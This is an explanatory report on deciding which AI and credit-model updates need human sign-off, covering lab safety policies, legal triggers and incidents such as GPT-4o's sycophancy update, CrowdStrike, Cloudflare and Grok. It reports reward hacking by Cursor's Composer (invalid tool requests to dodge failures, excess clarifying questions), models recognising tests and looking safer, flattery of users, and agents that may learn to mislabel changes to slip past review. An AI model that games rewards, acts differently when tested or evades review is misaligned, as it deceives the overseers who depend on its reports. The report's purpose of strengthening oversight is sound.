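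Anthropic can wait until the next Risk Report to cover a smaller update, so for these updates the reports work more like a periodic audit than a condition of release. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so an update released just after that date might not appear in one for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new releases, which describe a model and its test results.

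Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting deployment plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

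OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release. It also includes a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. A new feature can therefore trigger a review even if the weights stay the same.

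Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, examines the results and may ask for deeper tests, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The group also decides whether the framework applies when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

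Incremental updates are covered only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because the company may have to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned or distilled from one below the "High" capability level ordinarily need no further safety measures. (Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another.) The exemption doesn't extend to versions of OpenAI's most capable models, such as Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

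Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with this circularity by using a quick check to decide whether a full assessment is needed. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, though there may be an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When a later post-training run finishes, the company checks various saved versions for material changes in capability, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The framework requires another full assessment if the model has meaningfully improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

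Google DeepMind compares an updated model with the last version that had a full assessment, so ten small improvements since then can add up to a material one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a full review | All public models, in a report every 3–6 months | Every frontier model before external release, and other deployments that might reach a new danger level | A new frontier model before its first external release |
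| What triggers another one early | A "significantly more capable" model | An unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a significant change in how people can use the model | A material gain that could undermine the case for safety |
| What a small update is compared with | All models with published risk analyses | Not specified | The last fully assessed version |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not named in the rules on assessment |

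A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The same concern applies to the other two companies, since each decides for itself whether its model has changed enough to need another review.

These triggers are also based mainly on gains in capability. Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless, and such an update might not improve its benchmark scores. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but that evidence may come from users after release.

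The policies also change often. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's policy web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four since May 2024. An auditor checking whether an update needed review must first find out which version was in force at the time.

### OpenAI starts to review training as well as release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. One reason for the revision was that Astra appeared to be reaching the Critical level. Another was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

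OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

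OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

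For the example lender, promotion is a better point for sign-off than the start of training, because a credit model can't affect loan applicants while it is still in training. But a model that can run code and use the internet during training or testing can do harm before anyone decides to release it, so a lab with such models needs sign-off before training continues and again before release.

### Legal triggers for another review

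Under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

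If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the original model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and 10²³ if it doesn't.

Very few companies that adapt a model will reach the one-third threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so at the same compute per token, a company adapting it would have to train it on more than 5 trillion. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the adapters that weakened this model's refusals were trained on 1,600 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, that is 1.6 million tokens, or about one three-millionth of the threshold.

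In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg criticise a test based on compute alone. They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which whoever modifies the model assesses whether the change introduces new risks or increases existing ones. Their test would be better at catching dangerous changes that use little compute. The Commission's test is easier to apply and gives small firms a clear answer before they start work. A firm that had to assess every possible consequence might get that answer only after paying for extensive tests.

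The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, not when a lab should test its own updates. Under the same guidelines, further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses, and the provider's duties continue throughout that lifecycle.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a more relevant trigger. A company that has signed its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, must update its safety report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Further post-training, new tools or a serious incident could provide such grounds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment and update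 the report before releasing the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the Code and meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may" run "lighter-touch" tests at certain points, including when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the safety report needs updating. The framework doesn't guarantee these tests for every update.

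OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The second exemption saves the company from updating the report on a model it will soon surpass, but that model may stay in use after the new one comes out.

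California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning. Since January 2026, a developer has had to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

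The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Banks in Britain and America similarly write their own definitions of a material change. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law too, but the document has no separate test for a substantial modification. The closest equivalent is its list of reasons for updating safety reports on models covered by the EU Act. Google DeepMind's framework does use the term "substantial modification", and its test is the one based on material gains in capability.

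### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

All these rules concern very severe harm. The Preparedness Framework, for example, defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, the month it published that version of the framework, OpenAI released an update with a more ordinary fault, and OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release.

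The update was to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. This one combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about each user. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

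Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report flattery. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

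OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague warning from experienced people. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

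OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the A/B results are good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and run a trial phase with volunteers before some releases. It hadn't announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to tell users about such changes in future.

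In this case, the testers noticed a problem that the tests missed, but they couldn't name the fault and their doubts weren't enough to stop the release. Blocking every update that experts feel is "slightly off" could hold back many harmless ones, though OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often experts have such doubts about harmless updates. It might be sensible to delay the release briefly to work out what the testers had noticed. For instance, OpenAI could have written 50 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan, then compared how often the old and new versions praised it.

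The current capability triggers might all have missed this update, because a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable. So a business that uses a language model can't rely on the developer's safety policy to catch every change that matters to its customers. If the lender's supplier updates the model that drafts refusal letters, the lender has to test the letters itself.

### A new version every five hours

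OpenAI used people's reactions to train an occasional update. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built a system that does this continuously for its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning) that the system can release a new version as often as every five hours.

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
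2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
3. The new version goes through automated tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

| Measure | Change |
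|---|---|
| Model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how precise the figures are. The results also don't show that each new version was better than the last.

The speed is partly a requirement of the method, because training works best on data from the same version that the software is adjusting. Data from an older version make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

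Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what its developers wanted. In one case, the problem involved the tools Composer uses, for example to read files or run commands. The training software originally discarded any session with an invalid tool request. Composer learned to send invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

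The second case was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them. The share of responses containing an edit would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

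Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from live use, but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done. The researchers reason that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better.

The GPT-4o update shows the limits of this argument, because users liked the fault. The argument holds better for coding, since a flattering remark doesn't make a broken program run and users often delete bad code soon. But some faults stay hidden for longer. A user may keep an insecure edit because it appears to work, and the training software would then count it as a success.

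### What people can review at that pace

At one version every five hours, Cursor could produce 1,752 versions a year. It has not said whether a person approves each one. If every version had to wait a day for review, each cycle would take 29 hours instead of five, and Cursor would release fewer than six versions a week instead of about 34. It could keep training during the review, but then the training data would come from an outdated version.

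Reviewers could examine the training process instead. Both of Composer's tricks exploited rules that a person could have read in advance. Someone who saw that the software discarded sessions with invalid tool requests could have asked what a model would gain by making such requests. The reward also changes much less often than new versions appear, so a company could require sign-off for each change without slowing the loop much. The two fixes would also have needed review, since a model can find a way to exploit a new rule too.

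People can also decide when to stop the process. In August 2026 OpenAI described a system that gives staff this role when monitoring training and tests that involve tools. Software examines the model's internal signals at every token and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

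This kind of monitoring suits Cursor better than it would suit the lender. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, while the lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower has repaid. Jackson and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as coding agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours.

A slower human review could run alongside the fast loop. Once a week, for instance, reviewers could compare the current version with the reference version, looking for changes that the automated tests don't measure. About 34 versions could go live between reviews, so faults could still reach users, but weekly reviews would limit how long they lasted.

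All these checks become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

An update can look safer than it is if the new version recognises more of the tests. Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 4% of cases they take to be real and never in cases they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one recognises 50%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3.2% to 2.0%. An automated gate would record an improvement of more than a third, although users would see no difference.

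## How do changes escape review through the wrong label?

Suppose the example lender's monthly job once updated only a table of interest rates, and an engineer wrote code to log each run as a "data refresh". Later the team extended the job to refit the whole model but didn't change the label. The lender's policy requires sign-off for retraining but exempts data refreshes, so every refit now goes live without review. Nobody has broken a rule, and the log shows no missing approvals.

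A policy that exempts some kinds of change from review depends on someone labelling each change correctly. The change's author or the pipeline usually picks the label before any reviewer is involved, and the labelling can go wrong in several ways.

| How the label goes wrong | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| The pipeline applies an outdated label | The job logs a full refit as a "data refresh" |
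| The author picks a milder word | The team calls a new hyperparameter search "tuning" |
| Someone splits one change into several | The team raises the cut-off from 90% to 92% in four steps |
| A supplier changes something but keeps its name | A credit bureau starts estimating missing incomes in the column called "income" |
| An emergency route becomes the usual one | The team skips review for every refit because the model is "urgently stale" |

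If the lender reviews any change that affects more than 2% of decisions, each of the four steps could add about 1,500 refusals and go live without review, even though together they add 6,000. The EU's rules for capital models forbade splitting a change this way. Comparing each version with the reference version catches both deliberate splitting and small updates that add up unintentionally.

A change can get the wrong label because someone misapplies a sound rule by mistake, because someone gains from choosing the milder label, or because the rule itself is badly designed. In the last case, everyone applies the rule correctly and a risky change still escapes review. Training staff helps with honest mistakes, but it can't fix a badly designed rule.

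Incentives make mislabeling more harmful because they affect which changes reviewers see. Suppose the lender makes 100 changes in a year and reviewers would reject 10 of them. If staff mislabel 30 changes at random, reviewers see the other 70, including about 7 bad ones. If staff instead mislabel the 30 they most want to release, and those include 8 of the bad ones, reviewers see only 2 bad changes in 70. Judging by the committee's own figures, reviews then rarely find anything, and someone may propose exempting more changes.

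### Updates that counted as configuration

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to its sensor, the program that watches for attacks on a customer's computer. One kind, "Sensor Content", includes code and machine-learning models. CrowdStrike tested it by hand and automatically, and released it first to its own staff, then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

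"Rapid Response Content" lists patterns of behaviour that the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data and stressed that it "is not code or a kernel driver". A program called the Content Validator checked each update, and CrowdStrike had stress-tested the underlying template in March. But CrowdStrike did not stage the release, and customers had less control over when the content arrived.

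The July update contained a pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had existed since February. Nobody noticed because the earlier patterns and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new pattern required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

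CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online. It now tests every new pattern, releases content in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install it. It also corrected the number of fields and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

This was a design fault. The label was accurate, since a list of patterns isn't code, but bad data can still crash the program that reads it. The same distinction affected outside certification. CrowdStrike put each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests with the content files current at the time, but later content files reached the certified sensor without going through those tests.

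Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure involving a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its features, and software generated a new copy every five minutes and sent it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then returned duplicate rows, and the number of features rose from about 60 to more than the 200 that the software reading the file could handle. The software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages for more than two hours. Because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack.

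Customers on Cloudflare's older software had a problem that an uptime check would have missed. Their websites stayed up, but every request got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

In *Code Orange* (December 2025), Cloudflare acknowledged a "serious gap" between how it released software and how it released configuration changes. New software went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic rollback if anything looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped all these steps and reached the network within seconds.

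Cloudflare first called the file in the failed update a "feature configuration file". In its December post, it called the change "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier", and in *Code Orange* (2026) it described a failed rollout of a machine-learning classifier. All three descriptions are defensible, but a policy requiring review of model updates would probably have covered the change only under the last two.

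Cloudflare used the same fast route for urgent and routine changes, from defences against new attacks to customers' ordinary edits to their settings. On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had fixed this, an urgent security change sent by that route disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that such speed is often useful but "rarely necessary".

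By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and can reverse the changes automatically. If its software can't read a new file, it should now keep using the old one. Cloudflare also made its emergency procedures more widely available, because security controls had stopped staff from reaching tools they needed during both outages. It set up backup access for 18 important services and ran a drill with more than 200 people.

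A lender also needs an emergency route, for example to withdraw a faulty model on a Sunday. It could require a normal review within five working days of every emergency change, and automatically roll back the change if nobody completes the review in time. It should also count these changes. If a third of the year's refits used the emergency route, either the normal review is too slow or the team is avoiding it.

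### Changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had to explain three changes that affected Grok's behaviour without retraining its language model.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), reviewers had reportedly missed the edit before a larger update went live. If so, a small change with a large effect escaped review because it was part of a larger update, which is the opposite of splitting a large change into small ones.

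In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that this "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. So the change escaped review because someone bypassed a process that already covered prompts, not because the change had the wrong label. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night.

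In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which caused the behavior, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours. Old code made Grok too easily influenced by users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

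A later post from the Grok account attributed the problem to particular lines in the instructions, which the team had identified by experiment. One was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Most reviewers would probably have read that line without concern, so the edit needed to be tested on hostile posts as well as read. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

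The fix in May was a stricter check on prompt edits, but the faulty instructions in July took effect through a code update. A company that adds a check for one type of change needs to identify which other types can have the same effect. The lender, for example, can end up refusing the same applicant because of a new cut-off, a recalibration or a rule applied after the model's output.

### Unapproved versions at Westpac

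Westpac New Zealand had permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own models, but its supervisor, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, had to approve them. In 2016 the bank disclosed that it had been running "versions" of several models without the prior approval that revised rules had required since July 2014. Some of these models estimated credit card losses and default rates among rural and commercial property borrowers. Westpac had also changed which small businesses it counted as retail customers and which as corporate ones. The full disclosure appears in interest.co.nz's *RBNZ orders independent review of Westpac NZ's capital modelling*.

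An independent review found the problem was much larger. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017), 17 of the 35 capital models Westpac was using lacked approval, as did 21 of 32 others it had used since 2008. The Reserve Bank raised Westpac's minimum total capital ratio from 8% to 10%, excluding the usual buffer, and gave it 18 months to fix its governance or risk losing permission to use its own models.

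The evidence suggests error and weak controls rather than an incentive. Westpac estimated that its changes had raised its risk-weighted assets by more than $1 billion, whereas a bank abusing its models would try to lower its capital requirement. The Reserve Bank accepted that Westpac had not deliberately tried to reduce its capital. Staff may have treated a new version of an approved model as still approved, but the published accounts don't establish that they did.

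Westpac improved its processes, governance and staffing, and submitted new credit risk models for approval. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process* (2019) reports that Westpac kept its permission and that the extra requirement ended that December.

The lender could prevent this error by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the model file instead of a name. Software would then block "Credit Card Model" from running if its file differed from the approved one, unless a pre-approved plan covered the new version. PRA reviewers found that British firms' model inventories were inconsistent with the firms' policies. Fingerprints would also have given those reviewers a reliable way to check what was in use.

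### Retraining passed off as tuning

No clear public case of retraining being mislabelled as tuning had been found by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such mislabelling is rare, because companies seldom publish change logs and outsiders would see few signs of a successful mislabelling.

The closest case found concerns iRhythm, maker of the Zio AT wearable heart monitor. In September 2019 the company changed an algorithm. The FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) quotes the company's summary, which described the algorithm as "adjusted based on available data" to improve performance, with no changes that would significantly affect any clinical outcome. The company did not apply for a new clearance.

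The FDA disagreed with the classification. Its guidance includes questions for deciding whether a change needs an application, and the FDA concluded that iRhythm should have answered two of them differently, because the company had changed the device's performance specifications and needed data from patients to confirm that the device still worked as well as before. In effect, the company's description of the change assumed what those data were needed to show. A fault could have led the device to miss or misidentify abnormal heart rhythms.

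FDA inspectors visited almost three years after the change. The FDA cleared design updates to the device in October 2024 (Philpott, 2024, *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*). The algorithm's name and purpose are blacked out in the public letter, so it isn't clear whether "adjusted based on available data" meant refitting a model, moving a threshold or something else.

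Modellers can have a financial incentive to make unauthorized changes. In September 2025, US authorities charged a modeller at the hedge fund Two Sigma with fraud. The modeller allegedly earned about $23 million in a year with the help of unauthorized changes to trading models (Foley & Lardner, 2025). When the firm discovered the scheme, the modeller allegedly changed more parameters to hide the earlier changes. Two Sigma repaid the clients who had lost money.

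Even there, people disputed the label. A press report, *Hedge fund Two Sigma is hit by trading scandal*, quotes an unnamed person who said the modeller had changed only how the models were calibrated, not the models themselves. This distinction did not affect how much the clients lost. The report could not establish whether the firm had a policy against unauthorized calibrations.

| Case | Label | Was a model retrained? |
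|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Configuration data | No |
| Cloudflare | Configuration file | Not reported; the change affected the list of model inputs |
| Grok | Prompt edits and a code update | No |
| Westpac | Versions of existing models | Possibly, but the public accounts don't say how the versions differed |
| iRhythm | Adjustment with no significant clinical effect | Possibly, but the FDA redacted the details |
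| Two Sigma | Calibration, by one account | Parameters changed, apparently by hand |

The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Grok cases are analogies for retraining. They are good evidence that categories exempt from review can include dangerous changes, but they don't show how often companies mislabel retraining.

### Labels computed from what changed

The most direct remedy is to have software assign the label. The lender's pipeline could compare the new version's weights, features, data sources and training recipe with those of the reference version, count the changed decisions and set the label accordingly. The author could raise the label from minor to material but not lower it. The outdated "data refresh" label would then do no harm, because the software would detect that every parameter had changed.

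At Cloudflare, a simple count of features would have been enough to catch the change, since the number jumped from about 60 to more than 200. The count would have to cover the finished file, because a label based on the original edit would have been "database permissions", which doesn't indicate any effect on the bot model.

CrowdStrike's failure would have been harder to catch because the update had already passed an automatic check. The Content Validator was also written on the assumption that the sensor supplied 21 values, so it approved the update. Software that computes a label can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the system it checks. Releasing changes gradually, as both companies now do, limits the damage even when the label is wrong.

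Changes by suppliers are also hard to detect, because the lender may have no file to compare. Even with a file, the lender has to take the fingerprint at the right time. Ghifiardi and Rachman recorded fingerprints only at the start of their tests. Software replaced two model files partway through, so their original report attributed answers from the new files to the old ones. They now plan to take a fingerprint before and after each request and exclude the run's results if the fingerprint changes. For a language model on a supplier's servers, the lender could instead send the same 200 test requests every day and look for a sudden change in the answers.

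People can also get around a computed label by rerunning a refit with different random seeds. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of changing fewer than 2% of decisions. A team that tries up to five seeds has an 83% chance of getting at least one version under the 2% limit. The team may see this as choosing the most stable model, which is a reasonable aim, but the lender should log every attempt and include the number of attempts in the record for the version it releases.

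### Checking the labels

Someone outside the team that builds the models should own the rule for classifying changes, because a team under pressure to release an update will tend to interpret the rule leniently. At the lender, the validation group could own it. Any edit to the rule, or to the software that applies it, should count as a material change, since raising the limit from 2% to 5% of decisions could exempt many later updates from review.

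An owner who is too far from the work may write categories that don't fit it. Cloudflare lets its teams define which pieces of configuration need a gradual release, and when a risk review identifies a dangerous kind of change, the teams can quickly add it to those definitions. This draws on engineers' knowledge, but a team could leave out its own riskiest file. The lender could let teams propose categories and have the validation group decide.

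Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer guards against mislabeling and adds little work if there are few of them. The EU applied this principle to capital models by requiring banks to choose the more serious category when unsure. But this works only when the person labeling the change has doubts, and iRhythm expressed none in its summary. A better rule is to treat missing evidence as doubt, so that a change counts as material until someone has compared it with the reference version.

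Sending every doubtful case for a full review could overload reviewers. At $4,000 per review, five such cases a month would cost $240,000 a year. A reviewer could first spend an hour on each case and send only the serious ones for a full review.

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the changes marked minor. If 500 changes are marked minor in a year, 10 of them wrongly, and reviewers check 50, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 27 of the 500 could still be mislabelled. Random sampling is better at detecting widespread mislabelling than a single dangerous update, so the lender should also include some changes chosen for their effects, such as those that altered the most decisions.

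A cluster of changes just below a limit is another warning sign. Suppose the limit is 2% of decisions affected, and in one year 12 changes affected between 1.5% and 2% while only one affected between 2% and 2.5%. If each change were equally likely to fall above or below the limit, the chance of at least 12 of the 13 falling below it would be about 0.2%.

There may be an innocent explanation. Small changes are usually more common than large ones, and a team may have scaled a change back because of the limit, which is part of the limit's purpose. An alert should therefore prompt someone to look at the 12 changes together. If four of them raised the same cut-off within a month, they were probably one change split into four. Keeping the exact limit secret would make it harder to aim for, but it would also make it harder for honest teams to plan their work.

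### When AI agents write or classify the changes

An AI agent that writes a change often writes the description too. A reviewer who relies on that description is relying on the author's label, just as with a human author. The agent may also make a large change through dozens of small edits because that is how it works, without intending to avoid review. The lender can address this by classifying the combined effect of everything an agent does for one task.

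Incentives can also lead an agent to mislabel changes without anyone instructing it to. If training rewards the agent for changes that go live, it may learn which descriptions or sizes of change get through review most easily. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to send invalid requests when it was likely to fail.

The number of mislabelled changes also grows with volume. If agents raise the number of changes labelled minor from 500 to 5,000 a year and 2% are still mislabelled, the mislabelled changes rise from 10 to 100. A random sample of 50 would estimate the error rate about as well as before, but it would leave far more mislabelled changes in use.

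AI can also help classify changes, since software can read every change while reviewers see only a few. Cloudflare uses AI reviewers to compare code with its engineering rules, and a person must do an additional review when they find a possible departure. This arrangement is sensible because a false alarm takes some staff time, while an AI reviewer that could waive a review could let a dangerous change through. Cloudflare believes its new rules would have stopped both 2025 outages, but it wrote them with those outages in mind, so the next failure will be a better test.

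An AI classifier may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change, especially if both use the same underlying model. It may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. Ghifiardi and Rachman's proposed process, which is still untested, would give separate identities and storage permissions to whoever proposes a change, whoever evaluates it and whoever approves its release. An AI proposer would see only development data and have no access to the live system.

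The lender can test its own classifier by planting changes whose correct labels it already knows. For example, it could submit 40 material changes described as routine maintenance, half of them split into small edits, and count how many the classifier sends to a person.

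## How can a team decide which updates need sign-off?

The lender can sort its updates in three stages. It first checks whether the model's job or ingredients have changed. If they haven't, it measures how differently the new version behaves, then considers how much harm a fault could do before anyone noticed. Each update ends up on one of three routes:

- **Promote and log:** software promotes the new version and records the results.
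- **One signature:** a named person outside the team that built it spends about an hour on the results and signs before promotion.
- **Full governance review:** reviewers can run their own tests and refuse the change, at the $4,000 assumed earlier.

The limits in this section are illustrative.

### Has the model's job or its ingredients changed?

The lender asks six questions about each update. If the answer to any of them is yes, the update gets a full review, even if its measured effect is small, because the measurements can be misleading in such cases.

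| What changed? | Example | Why measurement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Approval scores now set interest rates too | The scores are identical |
| Affected population | The lender opens in another country | The test applications come from the old population |
| Data source | A different credit bureau supplies incomes | Some errors affect people missing from the test cases |
| Label definition | A good loan means six months of payments, not twelve | The same score refers to a different risk |
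| Objective | Training now maximises profit | The old measures may not track the new aim |
| Model type | Boosted trees replace logistic regression | The new type may fail in ways nobody has tested for |

A population counts as new when the lender decides to serve new people. Gradual drift in who applies doesn't count, because nearly every refit would then need a review. The question about model type is the most debatable, since the lender can measure much of the effect of a change in type. A team that often switches between two types and has good tests for both could drop that question.

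Software can answer most of these questions from the records of the new and reference versions. It can't tell whether the model's purpose has changed, because no file changes when a manager starts using the scores for something else. Someone has to ask the people who use the scores what they use them for, perhaps every quarter.

### How differently does the new version behave?

If all six answers are no, software scores the latest month of applications with both the new version and the reference version. It also tests both on older loans with known outcomes that the team kept out of training. The worst result determines the route.

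| Measure | Promote and log | One signature | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (share of decisions that change) | Up to 2% | 2–5% | Over 5% |
| Change in any group's approval rate | Up to 1 point | 1–3 points | Over 3 points |
| Loss of accuracy | Up to 0.5 points | 0.5–1 point | Over 1 point |
| Gap between predicted and actual repayment rates | Up to 1 point | 1–2 points | Over 2 points |

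A missing test result should count against an update, because otherwise a broken test would make the update easier to release. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small language model that trains on problems it sets itself. The model's release gate treats any unmeasured check as a failure.

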